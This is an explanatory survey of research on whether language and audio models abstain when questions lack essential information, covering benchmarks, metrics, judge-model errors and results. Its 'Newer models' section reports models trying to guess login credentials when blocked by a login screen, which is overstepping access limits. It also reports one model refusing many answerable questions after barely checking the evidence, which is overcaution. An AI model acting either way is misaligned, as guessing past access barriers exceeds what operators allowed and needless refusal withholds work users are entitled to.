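# Recognising unanswerable questions: why language and audio models answer when essential information is missing

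## What makes a question unanswerable and how detection is measured

A question is unanswerable when the available information does not determine the answer. Suppose a dog owner tells a chatbot that the vet prescribed prednisone at 5 mg per kilogram of body weight and asks how much to give, but doesn't mention the dog's weight. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to introduce a large set of test questions for language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots. A 6 kg terrier would need 30 mg and a 30 kg retriever 150 mg, so a reply that gives a single dose is a guess, and a good reply asks for the dog's weight instead.

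Language models often name a figure anyway, and so do audio-language models, which take recorded speech in place of typed text. Researchers would prefer the models to abstain. Kirichenko and colleagues count any reply that holds back from a definite answer as abstention, including an "I don't know", a request for the missing fact, a correction of the question, and a partial answer that leaves the doubtful part open. Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) are a little stricter in *Know Your Limits*, a survey of the field. They treat a reply that reframes the question as a failure to follow instructions, so two studies can classify the same reply differently.

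### Answerable from what?

In the dog case, the weight is missing for every reader, whether a model or a vet. *Pardon?* (Huang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a study of spoken questions, likewise defines answerability independently of the model being tested. A recording scores 1 if it contains enough for a human listener to work out the answer and 0 if it does not. For text, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines the same property for a question and the passage supplied with it. The pair passes if some plausible answer exists given the information in the passage. Applying this test doesn't require knowing the correct answer, and the passage may even be wrong. For example, a question about where a singer was born passes when paired with an article that gives the wrong birthplace.

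In one example from Joren and colleagues, "Ali lives in Paris" does not settle which country Ali lives in, because Texas also has a Paris. Adding that Ali took the train from Paris to Marseille does settle it. Their definition requires more than a likely guess, so the first statement alone is insufficient even though most people would answer France and usually be right. How much more it requires is a matter of judgement, and annotators will sometimes disagree.

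"I don't know" can also be the right reply for different reasons, which call for different remedies. A model may never have learned a recorded fact, such as who chaired a small-town school board in 1962, but a bigger model or a web search can supply it. Nobody knows whether people invented mathematics or discovered it, so no search will settle that question. The dog's weight is missing from the message, but the owner can easily weigh the dog and add the figure.

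Researchers draw these distinctions differently. Wen and colleagues group incomplete questions with unknowable ones, and separate both from gaps in a model's own knowledge and from requests that a model should refuse on ethical grounds. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) makes finer distinctions, with separate test sets for information missing from the question, information missing from the accompanying text, and things nobody can know. The mathematics question comes from SelfAware, a collection of unknowable questions introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2023). Of 2,858 candidates gathered from sites such as Quora, the collection includes the 1,032 that three annotators all considered unanswerable.

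### The kinds of missing information

*Can Speech LLMs Recognize When Audio Evidence Is Insufficient?* (Nesterenko, Doronicheva et al., 2026) sorts unanswerable questions about a recording or passage by why they can't be answered. Questions from SQuAD 2.0, a 2018 reading test, illustrate its main categories.

The simplest kind of unanswerable question asks about an absent entity. For example, a passage quotes the sea-level projection from a climate panel's Third Assessment Report, and the question asks for the projection in the Fourth, which the quoted sentence never mentions. With an absent attribute, the passage mentions the entity but not the property the question asks about. One passage reports that a 2011 study traced the Black Death to the bacterium *Y. pestis*, and the question asks who discovered *Y. pestis*. A question with a false presupposition assumes something the passage doesn't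 establish. One passage says that the broadcaster BSkyB waived a charge for subscribers with two or more premium channels, and the question asks what service BSkyB gave away unconditionally. Nesterenko and colleagues expect absent attributes and false presuppositions to cause the most trouble, because the material overlaps with the question enough to suggest a plausible answer.

Questions that users type without a passage can be unanswerable for other reasons. The dog question has an underspecified context because its meaning is clear but a fact about the situation is missing. A question has underspecified intent when it is unclear what the user means. Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, give the example of asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out. Films of that name came out in 1967 and 2006, so adding "2006" to the question makes it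 clear which one the user means. Kirichenko and colleagues use both categories, alongside false premises, unknown answers, subjective questions and questions whose answers have changed since the model's training. They warn that their scenarios overlap. The dog's weight, for example, is also an absent attribute.

### When the model already knows the answer

The passage for the *Y. pestis* question does not name the bacterium's discoverer. Alexandre Yersin identified it in 1894, however, and a model trained on encyclopedias has very likely been trained on that fact. If the model answers "Yersin", it fails under a rule that only the passage counts, even though it has given a curious reader what they wanted.

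This happens often enough to distort scores. Joren and colleagues found that leading models of 2024 answered correctly in 35–62% of cases where the supplied text was insufficient. They attribute most of this to memory, though other things contributed. A yes/no question gives a guesser even odds, an ambiguous question may have an interpretation that the model happens to pick, and sometimes the automatic rater that labelled the text insufficient was wrong. (That rater agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 hard test cases.)

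One response is to tell the model which sources it may use. The prompt in *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) tells the model to use only the passage and to output UNANSWERABLE if the passage does not supply the answer. "Yersin" is then an error even if it is correct. Kirichenko and colleagues instead excluded a version of Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, after finding that many of its supposedly unanswerable questions could be answered without a passage. *Challenges in Information-Seeking QA* (2020) re-examined 800 questions labelled unanswerable in six languages and found that some were ordinary factual questions that had been paired with the wrong article and could be answered from elsewhere on the web. A figure for how often a model answers unanswerable questions therefore means little unless the reader knows which sources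 the model was allowed to use.

### SQuAD 2.0 and the making of test items

The original SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test built on Wikipedia paragraphs, guaranteed that every question had an answer in its paragraph. A system could do well by picking the phrase that looked most related to the question, without checking that the text supported it. To remove that shortcut, *Know What You Don't Know* (Rajpurkar, Jia and Liang, 2018) introduced SQuAD 2.0, which adds 53,775 unanswerable questions to the old answerable ones. Paid crowdworkers wrote the new questions. Each had to be relevant to its paragraph, so that a lack of shared words would not reveal it as unanswerable, and the paragraph had to contain a plausible wrong answer of the right type. In one example, the worker asked for the name of a 1937 treaty. The paragraph mentions a 1937 treaty on whale hunting without naming it, but a few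 words later it names the Bald Eagle Protection Act of 1940.

Roughly half of all wrong answers to unanswerable questions, from both people and machines, exactly matched the decoy phrase planted in the passage. On SQuAD 2.0, the best system at the time scored 66.3 on a measure of word overlap with the right answer, compared with 89.5 for humans and 48.9 for a program that always abstained. Questions that a program had made unanswerable, by swapping in a different name or attaching a different paragraph, were much easier to detect. The best score on SQuAD 2.0 was 15.4 points below the best score on either of these automatically generated sets.

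Hand-written questions can also be flawed. When Rajpurkar and colleagues checked 100 of the unanswerable questions, 7 had answers, so a flawless model would appear to be wrong on about 7% of them. Others barely make sense. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) traces "What isn't the gender income inequality in Bahrain?" to a worker who changed "is" to "isn't" in an existing question.

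That habit also left a pattern in the data. According to *What do Models Learn from Question Answering Datasets?* (2020), 85% of the SQuAD 2.0 training questions containing "n't" and 89% of those containing "never" are unanswerable. When a question was negated, a model trained on SQuAD 2.0 still gave the original answer less than 3% of the time, while models trained on other datasets did so 48% to 94% of the time. The SQuAD 2.0 model had probably learned to abstain when it saw words like "never", rather than to understand negation.

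Researchers have since come to use SQuAD 2.0 more as a source of questions than as a competition. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (2025) uses a balanced sample of 4,000 of its questions to study what happens inside models. Nesterenko and colleagues tested audio models on 235 of its unanswerable questions, using paragraphs read aloud by people. *AbstentionBench* also includes the dataset. SQuAD 2.0 is publicly available, so current models may have been trained on its questions.

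Deleting information from an answerable question is quicker than writing a new one. Kirichenko and colleagues took mathematics and science problems that had text before the final question and deleted all of that text, keeping the intact versions for comparison. Majmudar and Filatova (2026), in *Load-Bearing Context*, used linguistics-olympiad puzzles, in which the solver infers the rules of an unfamiliar language from a handful of translated sentences, and removed only one sentence from each. In a puzzle on Pali, an ancient Indian language, only one example contains *hoti* ("is"), and removing it takes away a word needed to answer two of the questions. Of 53 puzzles, 46 had at least one sentence that the questions depended on in this way.

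Even so, the models they tested often answered correctly after the deletion. The models may have memorised published puzzles, or rebuilt the missing form from related words that remained. The criterion for a necessary sentence is based only on whole words, so it can miss a stem that recurs elsewhere. Majmudar and Filatova conclude that deletion provides little information when outside knowledge can supply what was removed. Huang and colleagues do the equivalent in speech by replacing the audio that contains the answer with silence or noise.

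Whichever method is used, each unanswerable item needs a matching answerable one. If the two classes come from different sources, they will differ in length, vocabulary and topic, and a system can tell them apart without noticing that anything is missing. The "never" questions show how easily this happens. Itai and colleagues build pairs from one template that differ only in the phrase that should trigger abstention. *Knowing When Not to Answer* describes a stricter design for questions that require several facts. The same question appears in both classes, so a system that reads only the question can do no better than chance. In the unanswerable version, the paragraph containing one needed fact is replaced with the most similar paragraph that lacks it.

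### The measures

A test might give a model 100 answerable and 100 unanswerable questions and count how often it abstains on each kind. Abstention recall is the share of unanswerable questions on which the model abstains. The false-answer rate is the share of unanswerable questions to which it gives a substantive answer; papers also call this hallucination, fabrication or over-answering. The over-refusal rate, or over-abstention rate, is the share of answerable questions on which it abstains. Abstention precision is the share of all its abstentions that are on unanswerable questions. The table compares three imaginary models.

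| | Always abstains | Never abstains | Abstains selectively |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstentions on 100 unanswerable questions | 100 | 0 | 60 |
| Abstentions on 100 answerable questions | 100 | 0 | 10 |
| Abstention recall | 100% | 0% | 60% |
| False-answer rate | 0% | 100% | 40% |
| Over-refusal rate | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Abstention precision | 50% | undefined | 86% |

The model that always abstains has perfect recall and gives no false answers, but it is useless because it never answers any question. Recall cannot distinguish this model from an excellent one unless it is reported with precision or an over-refusal rate. Combining recall and precision into their usual average, the F1 score, does not help much, because the model that always abstains scores 0.67 and the selective model scores 0.71.

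Precision can mislead because it depends on the ratio of answerable to unanswerable questions. If the selective model receives 1,000 answerable questions and 100 unanswerable ones, it abstains on 100 of the answerable questions and still on 60 of the unanswerable ones. Its precision falls from 86% to 37.5%, even though its behaviour, and therefore its recall and over-refusal, have not changed.

Papers also use the same name for different measures. Wen and colleagues define abstention recall with a formula that also counts wrong answers to answerable questions as missed abstentions, reasoning that a model should abstain when it would otherwise be wrong. If the selective model gets 10 answerable questions wrong, its recall by that formula is 60 out of 110, or 55%. Kirichenko and colleagues use the simpler definition in the table. Hedged replies cause a smaller discrepancy. Nesterenko and colleagues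 count them separately, so recall and the false-answer rate no longer add up to 100%.

Some methods produce a score, such as an estimated probability that the question is unanswerable, and the user chooses the threshold above which the system abstains. The usual measure for these methods is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen unanswerable question gets a higher score than a randomly chosen answerable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two unanswerable questions score 0.9 and 0.6 and two answerable ones score 0.7 and 0.2, the unanswerable question scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. Because AUROC doesn't depend on a particular threshold, it doesn't measure how many false answers or refusals a system would produce in use.

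An AUROC also depends on which two groups the score is meant to separate. Nesterenko and colleagues use only unanswerable questions and test whether a score identifies those the model will answer anyway. They leave out answerable questions because a score that only detects the type of question would get a high AUROC on a mixed set without helping to predict which unanswerable questions the model will answer.

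### Judge models

All these counts depend on deciding which replies are abstentions. A reply such as "it depends on her weight, but 50 mg is typical" is hard to classify, and benchmarks contain tens of thousands of replies, so most researchers use another language model, the judge, to label them. *AbstentionBench* uses a small open model, Llama 3.1 8B. Its prompt contains the question, the reply, reference answers and a description of what abstention looks like in each scenario, and it must output yes or no. On replies that the researchers had labelled by hand, it was right 88% of the time. It identified 83% of the real abstentions, and 86% of the replies it labelled as abstentions were real ones. GPT-4o, a larger model, wrongly labelled fewer replies as abstentions but identified only 77% of the real ones.

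Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, work out what such errors do to a reported rate. Let *s* be the share of real abstentions that the judge recognises and *f* the share of real answers that it mistakes for abstentions. If the true abstention rate is *t*, the judge will on average report

*s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*).

For the *AbstentionBench* judge, *s* is 0.83, and its accuracy and precision imply an *f* of roughly 0.09. A model that abstains on 60 of 100 unanswerable questions will appear to abstain on about 53, and one that abstains on 20 will appear to abstain on about 24, so the 40-point gap between them shrinks to about 30. The judge's errors raise the reported rate for models that abstain on less than about 35% of the questions and lower it for those that abstain on more. Subtracting *f* from the reported rate and dividing the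 result by *s* − *f* corrects for this, so a reported rate of 0.53 becomes (0.53 − 0.09) / 0.74, or roughly 0.6.

The correction works only if *s* and *f* hold for the replies in question, and they may not. The *AbstentionBench* prompt also includes the true label, which states whether the question called for abstention. The instructions describe that label as possibly noisy and tell the judge to rely mainly on other things. Still, seeing the label might well make the judge more likely to count a borderline reply as an abstention when the question is unanswerable than when it is answerable, and a single pair of error rates would not show that difference.

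Human labels are also an imperfect standard. In *DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark that tests retrieved text and memory together, a judge sorts replies into abstentions, denials of the question's premise and attempted answers. On 70 sampled replies, the judge matched the majority of three annotators 96% of the time and agreed with the individual annotators more than they agreed with one another. Most of the disputed replies both abstained and denied the premise. Merging those two labels resolves those disagreements for anyone who only wants a false-answer rate. It does not help Huang and colleagues, whose judge must distinguish a request for the missing words from a bare refusal because they give the refusal half marks.

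When judges err, they seem more often to count a reply as an abstention when people do not, which makes the false-answer rate look lower than it is. In *AgentAbstain* (2026), a test of models that carry out tasks, the judge differed from the human majority on 4 of 200 replies, every time in that direction. A later check with outside annotators found 2 disagreements in 80, one in each direction. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), the judge disagreed with a human annotator on 16 of 100 replies and over-counted abstention in 10 of them. The paper accepts this bias on the ground that it does not favour any particular model, but the check could not have revealed favouritism, because all 100 replies came from GPT-4o-mini, which was also the judge. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) advises researchers to justify any assumption that a judge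 errs equally on different models, and warns that when two models are nearly tied, even a modest remaining bias can put the wrong one ahead.

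## How often language models answer when information is missing

How often models answer depends heavily on the kind of question. Across the 20 datasets in *AbstentionBench*, most language models from 2024 and early 2025 did so on roughly 30% to 50% of the questions where they should have abstained. On individual datasets, the share ranged from nearly zero to nearly 100%. Newer models still vary this much from test to test, although a few of the best now abstain almost every time they should on some tests.

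### AbstentionBench

Kirichenko and colleagues at Meta searched the research literature on abstention and uncertainty and listed 82 datasets. They read each one and kept those in which at least some questions call for abstention. After a few additions of their own, they had over 35,000 unanswerable questions, along with answerable ones for comparison, on subjects from medicine to moral dilemmas. They gave these to 20 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro and several sizes of Meta's Llama. The small judge model described above classified each reply as an abstention or an answer.

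The questions fall into six scenarios. The table gives the recall of Llama 3.1 8B, one of the smaller models, on each.

| Scenario | Why the model should abstain | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Stale | The answer may have changed since the model's training | 95% |
| Underspecified intent | It is unclear what the user means | 82% |
| Answer unknown | Nobody knows the answer | 79% |
| Subjective | The answer depends on personal views | 73% |
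| Underspecified context | A needed fact about the situation is missing | 69% |
| False premise | The question assumes something untrue | 53% |

Other models had similar trouble with the lower half of the table. Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 32B had the best average, but its recall on false premises, subjective questions and missing context still varied widely between datasets.

Kirichenko and colleagues made three of the datasets by altering existing tests. GSM8K contains school arithmetic problems, GPQA contains very hard science questions, and MMLU is a broad exam from which they took three mathematics subjects. They deleted all the text before the final question, so a problem such as "Sam buys 4 boxes of 6 pencils and gives away 5. How many pencils does Sam have left?" would become "How many pencils does Sam have left?" The altered versions are called GSM8K-Abstain, GPQA-Abstain and MMLU-Math-Abstain.

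Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of the shortened GSM8K problems, 70% of those from MMLU and 53% of those from GPQA. Deleting all the given information from the pencil problem makes the gap obvious, so the 91% may overstate how well the model notices missing information. MMLU and GPQA are multiple-choice, and a list of options may encourage a model to pick one.

The easiest dataset was a set of "known unknowns", questions about things like future events and unsolved problems. Some models abstained on nearly all of them. The hardest was MediQ, a set of multiple-choice medical questions from which Kirichenko and colleagues had removed all information about the patient. Models abstained on almost none of them. The wording of a question about the future probably shows that it can't be answered, whereas a medical question with no patient information can still look like an ordinary exam question.

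Larger models did little better than smaller ones. The table shows averages over all the datasets. It gives a model's size, in billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), if the model's name includes it.

| Model | Accuracy on answerable questions | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 74% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
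| Qwen 2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Llama 70B | 81% | 46% |

The largest Llama has about fifty times as many parameters as the smallest, but its recall is only two points higher. The judge's mistakes also make such a small difference hard to trust. If the judge's error rates on the hand-labelled replies applied to all replies, the true recall of the three Llama models would be about 77%, 74% and 80%. They would then answer about a fifth to a quarter of the questions they should not answer, rather than a third, and size would still make little difference.

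Accuracy did not reliably predict abstention either. The most accurate model in the table has by far the lowest recall, which Kirichenko and colleagues attribute to its extra training in step-by-step reasoning. The relation between accuracy and abstention also varied by dataset. On GSM8K-Abstain, models that solved more of the intact problems also abstained more often on the shortened ones. But on FreshQA, a set of questions about current affairs, more accurate models abstained less often when the answer had recently changed, perhaps because a model that has learned more about recent events is more likely to repeat an outdated answer.

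Over-refusal was uncommon. On most datasets, nearly all of the models' abstentions were on questions that called for abstention, so the models could have abstained more without much harm. A system prompt (instructions placed before the conversation) that described when to abstain raised recall, the share of such questions on which the models abstained.

All of these models are now old, and some of the questions are out of date too. Kirichenko and colleagues marked a FreshQA question as unanswerable if its answer changed between October and December 2024, after the models' training data ended. A model trained on data from 2026 may well have learned the new answer, but giving it would still count as a failure to abstain.

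### Questions about things that do not exist

In *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) test false presuppositions on a larger scale, with 62,411 invented concepts. Of these, 36,901 are technical terms and the rest are names of events, places and creative works. To invent a term, their program replaced part of a real one. For example, "nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", whose first word blends "enteric" and "macromolecule". To invent a name, the program joined a common opening, such as "Methods in", to a rarer phrase, such as "Intelligent Human". It then searched more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) from web pages, books and academic papers, and discarded any invented term or name that appeared there.

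Some prompts ask whether the concept exists, while others assume it does and ask what it means, when it first appeared or where it was discovered. The paper counts any reply that doesn't abstain as a hallucination, so its hallucination rate is a false-answer rate.

Six widely used open models answered questions about the full set of terms. Google's Gemma 3 12B gave false answers 73.3% of the time, and Llama 3.1 8B 7.3%. On average, the six models gave false answers to 16.2% of the questions about whether a concept exists and 33.4% of those about what it means. The gap between the two kinds of question was far wider for some of the other models, which Jung and Gonen tested on a sample of the terms. The figures below are false-answer rates on that sample.

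| Model | Does it exist? | What does it mean? | When did it originate? | Where? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 33.3% | 87.3% | 69.3% | 85.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B, low reasoning | 4.1% | 54.8% | 55.0% | 72.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.8% | 35.0% | 2.3% | 15.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.3% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 3.6% |

GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, almost never said an invented term was real when asked whether the term existed, but it named a place nearly three times out of four when asked where such a term came from. So it could often tell that a term was suspect, but an ordinary question didn't prompt it to check. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed little difference on invented names, doing about as badly when asked whether they existed (29.3%) as when asked what they meant (28.6%).

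Model size had a less regular effect than in *AbstentionBench*. Among the Qwen 3 models, false answers about the meaning of invented names fell from 31.0% at 1.7 billion parameters to 9.9% at 14 billion, then rose to 23.5% at 32 billion. Llama's 70B model did worse than its 8B model in seven of eight comparisons. Specialist training had an equally irregular effect. A medical version of Gemma gave false answers to 47% of questions about invented medical terms, compared with 90% for the general model, but a legal version of Mistral gave false answers to 90% of questions about invented legal terms, compared with 64% for the general model.

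Part of the good performance comes from general caution, since the models that abstained most on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on common real ones. Jung and Gonen examined 64 abstentions closely and found that 23 still made specific claims about related concepts. In 11 of those 23, some of the information was wrong or made up.

The scoring rule counts any information about an invented concept as false, which is sometimes harsh. One of the invented terms is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can affect the skin, and dermatitis is skin inflammation, so a model that explains the phrase as a skin reaction to levamisole has read it much as a doctor might. It is harder to defend an answer that says when or where somebody discovered it. Somebody may also have used a phrase even if it doesn't appear in a collection of text.

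Jung and Gonen argue that testing models on invented concepts, such as entermolecule chemistry, is useful even though users are unlikely to ask about them. Their reason is that models respond to invented concepts much as they do to rare real ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and dataset, abstention rates on invented and rare concepts had a correlation of 0.76, against 0.32 for invented and common concepts. Jung and Gonen also noticed that commercial chatbots with web search often abstain correctly, probably because the search finds nothing. Search helps less with rare terms that return a few results, and not at all where privacy or cost rules it out.

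### Guessing at recorded facts

A model may guess the meaning of a rare but real term it does not know, even though that meaning is written down somewhere. AA-Omniscience, a test from the firm Artificial Analysis, measures this kind of guessing. A model that had learned every recorded fact would never need to abstain on AA-Omniscience, so it differs from a test of unanswerable questions. The two are easy to confuse because both count replies that should have been "I don't know".

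Another difference is that a guess can be right only if the question has an answer. Suppose a test of 100 recorded facts gives a point for each right answer and takes one away for each wrong answer. A model that gets 50 right, gets 10 wrong and abstains on 40 scores 40. If it guesses on 16 of those 40 and gets half of them right, it has 58 right and 18 wrong, and still scores 40. Guessing on 16 unanswerable questions would produce 16 false answers.

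On closed-book questions, which a model answers from memory, Claude Mythos 5.1 abstains less often than Mythos 5 and gives more right answers and more wrong ones, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the newer model. Its net score is slightly lower, but the difference is within the margin of error. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model is more accurate overall than Opus 4.8 but makes slightly more false factual claims, and that in testing it stated a surprising number of answers confidently when it was unsure. These results don't measure how either model responds when the question itself is missing information.

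### Puzzles with one example removed

The linguistics puzzles of Majmudar and Filatova do test that, and with a much smaller gap than the deletions in *AbstentionBench*. Each puzzle has, on average, 16 pairs of a sentence and its translation, and Majmudar and Filatova's Question Damage Score estimates how much the removal of one pair would hurt. For pair *j*, the score is

*D*(*j*) = the number of questions that need a word found in pair *j* and in no other pair.

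A question "needs" a word if the word appears in the question or its official answer. In the Pali puzzle, the pair containing *hoti* scores 2.

Majmudar and Filatova made two damaged versions of each puzzle, one without its highest-scoring pair and one without a randomly chosen pair. They gave all 106 versions to GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash. They told the models to use only the supplied material and to write "N/A" for any question they could not answer from it. GPT-5.4 abstained on 2 versions, Gemini on 6 and Claude on 30, counting any for which a model produced no output.

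Even those abstentions mostly had little to do with the deletions. Some were on puzzles the model had also declined to answer when intact. Excluding these, GPT-5.4 never abstained, Gemini abstained twice and Claude abstained 21 times. Claude's abstentions were split almost evenly between random deletions (10) and targeted ones (11). If Claude had been responding to the missing words, it should have abstained much more often after the targeted deletions.

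The same models did better when asked to look for damage. Majmudar and Filatova showed each model an original puzzle with its answers, then the version without its highest-scoring pair, and asked whether the answers could still be worked out. Of the 46 puzzles that were damaged according to the score, Gemini called 33 unsolvable, Claude 28 and GPT-5.4 23. This is easier than noticing a gap unprompted, because the model can compare the two versions. Still, Gemini abstained on only 4 of the 53 targeted versions when asked to solve them. Similarly, GPT-OSS expressed doubt about invented terms only when asked whether they existed.

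Failing to abstain is less serious when the answer is right. In 21 of the 53 puzzles, Gemini scored at least as well on a version it had called unsolvable as on the original. Its score on a Cherokee puzzle rose from 70% to 90% after the deletion. Each model attempted each version only once, so some of the improvements may be luck, but the ties suggest that the missing pair often made no difference to the output. A model that answers correctly from memory breaks the instruction to use only the material supplied, but it does not necessarily mislead anyone. The study is therefore better evidence that models ignore such an instruction than that they invent answers.

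### Newer models

Laboratories also test how their own models respond when material is missing. Anthropic uses the term "input hallucination" for when Claude claims to have a tool that nobody provided or invents the content of an input that isn't there. In its September 2026 tests, Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 less likely to do this than its earlier models. The tests were part of an automated audit in which one model probes another in about 4,100 simulated sessions and a third model scores the results. Anthropic treats those scores mainly as a way to compare models, so they don't measure how often Mythos 5.1 would make up a missing input.

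*Honesty & Hallucinations*, an outside summary of Anthropic's results, reports that an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, slightly more often than Opus 4.6 (76.0%) and much more often than the smaller Haiku 4.5 (56.7%). Mythos Preview still accepted about one false premise in five.

The results were less encouraging in another of Anthropic's tests, where Claude had to complete tasks on a computer but a login screen blocked the way and the instructions contained no password. Every Claude model in the test, including Mythos 5.1, tried to guess the login details every time. Some of Anthropic's training tasks had rewarded such guesses. A wrong password does less harm than a wrong dose of prednisone because the computer rejects it, but the models guessed even though it could hardly have been more obvious that the password was missing.

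Robots face a similar problem when an instruction doesn't fit the scene in front of them. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tests six models that can plan a robot's actions on 6,069 instructions that call for abstention, each paired with an image. The models' abstention rates ranged from 9.2% (Qwen 3.5 27B) to 39.0% (Gemini 2.5 Flash). They abstained most often (41.3%) when the thing the instruction referred to was missing, and least often (2.6%) when it was unclear which thing the instruction meant. Size made little difference among the three versions of GPT-5.4, as with Llama two years earlier.

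The best results so far come from *EarthRecord* (November 2026), which has models use tools to examine satellite images and work out how land has changed. Only 12 of its questions have too little evidence to answer, and the correct response to these is to abstain. Each model tried each of the 12 questions three times, for 36 runs per model. Ten models abstained in at least 30 runs. The other two, Kimi K2.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, abstained in 20 and 5 runs respectively.

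Some of the ten models also abstained on a great many questions they could have answered. The table compares five models on the unanswerable questions and on two kinds of answerable question, one requiring recognition and the other a calculation.

| Model | Abstentions in 36 unanswerable runs | Over-refusal, recognition | Over-refusal, calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 35 | 4.2% | 0.0% |
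| GPT-6 Sol | 35 | 4.6% | 0.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 38.8% | 0.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 33 | 40.2% | 41.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-6 Astra's perfect record on the unanswerable questions looks less impressive given how it refused recognition questions. In 95% of those refusals it had not looked at any images, and it typically stopped after two tool uses, so it had barely searched for evidence and had not found it insufficient. Claude Opus 5.5 abstained on recognition questions far less often, and typically used a tool 12 times before doing so.

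The test had too few unanswerable questions, all on one subject, to establish how well Claude Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Sol would do elsewhere. Other recent models respond much less to missing information on multiple-choice questions. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (2026), which tested eight models, removing the correct option raised abstention by only 1.5 to 11.1 percentage points.

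## Multiple-choice questions with no correct option

Deleting the correct option turns any multiple-choice test into a test of abstention. The question still has an answer, and the model may know it. But none of the options match that answer, so the model has to reject them all instead of choosing the best one.

*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (Kim and Jung, 2026) describes a mathematics test question that asks for the sum of an infinite series. The correct option was 1.581, and GPT-5-mini calculated 1.58198 and chose it. Kim and Jung then deleted that option and told the model to write ABSTAIN if none of the choices was correct. The model calculated 1.58198 again, wrote that 1.618 was the closest choice, and picked it. On another question it found the right answer, 3, wrote that it was not among the choices, and then picked 6, the answer to a better-known problem.

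Choosing the nearest option can be sensible in a real exam, because exams contain mistakes. Kim and Jung dropped 47 of their initial 1,237 questions for errors in the answer key and 72 because another option might also be correct. One of these asks for the ratio of 15 toucans to 60 parrots and offers both 1:04 and 15:60. But this reason for choosing the nearest option no longer applies when the instructions tell students to abstain if nothing fits.

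### Why the highest-scoring option always gives an answer

When a model answers with an option's letter, it gives each letter a score. A standard formula turns the scores into probabilities:

*p*(option) = e^(its score) / the sum of e^(score) over all the options listed.

Suppose a model hears a dog barking and has to name the animal. The scores below are invented.

| Option | Score | Full list | "Dog" deleted | "Dog" deleted, "none" added |
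|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 6 | 97% | | |
| Cat | 2 | 2% | 67% | 53% |
| Bird | 1 | 1% | 24% | 20% |
| Frog | 0 | 0.2% | 9% | 7% |
| None of the above | 1 | | | 20% |

Removing the correct option, "dog", raises the model's probability for "cat" from 2% to 67%, even though the score for "cat" stays the same, because the remaining probabilities must still add up to 100%. These probabilities only compare the options with one another, so they don't show whether all of them are bad. Adding "none of the above" helps only if it scores higher than the best wrong option.

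A real model processes the shortened list afresh, so its scores may change too. *When Multiple Choices Are Correct* (Munot, 2026) tested three "decision models", which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. On lists with no correct option, the top choice still had an average probability of 0.49 to 0.87. Two models, Jev and Liquid d1, answered every such list. The third, GPT-6 Luna Decisions, can refuse, and it refused 46% of the lists made of unrelated options, compared with about 5% of other lists. It gave no reasons, so it is unclear whether it refused because no option fitted.

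In the invented example, the model's confidence in its choice drops from 97% to 67%. But in *When No Answer Is Correct*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that six models that answer questions about videos had nearly the same confidence in their choice whether or not the list contained the correct option. The models usually gave "none of the above" a probability close to zero.

*LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option* (2024) proposed that models treat their choice as the best available rather than as uniquely correct. The scoring formula explains why that always produces an answer, but it doesn't fully explain why GPT-5-mini chose an option even after writing out its working and finding that the result matched nothing on the list. Wang and colleagues suggest that models learn to do this from extensive training on multiple-choice questions, nearly all of which have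 a correct option.

### Questions about sounds

Kuan and Lee (2026), in *AQUA-Bench*, test audio-language models on recordings of animals, musical instruments and human sounds such as coughs, and on MMAU, a broader audio test. They make questions unanswerable in three ways:

- **Correct option absent.** The recording is of a dog, and the options are cat, bird, lion, frog and "none of the above".
- **Options of the wrong category.** The question asks which instrument is playing, and the options are moods such as "happy" and "sad".
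- **Question not answerable from the audio.** The question asks what colour the barking dog is.

Conditional accuracy on these questions counts only items whose answerable version the model got right. If a model identifies 80 of 100 animals from lists of options, then rejects 20 of those 80 lists once the correct option is removed, it scores 25%. This keeps a model from losing marks for failing to identify the animal, but it also means that a weak model's score depends on very few items. LTU identified only 5% of the animals, so its 61.1% on the lists without the correct option is weak evidence that it can tell when no option is correct.

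The table gives results for animal sounds. The last three columns are conditional accuracies.

| Model | Answerable version | Correct option absent | Wrong category | Not answerable from audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 96.4% | 20.5% | 83.6% | 86.5% |
| BALSa-MA | 96.4% | 74.9% | 90.2% | 79.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 93.8% | 55.3% | 82.0% | 64.6% |
| GPT-4o-Audio | 86.1% | 51.0% | 86.1% | 80.0% |
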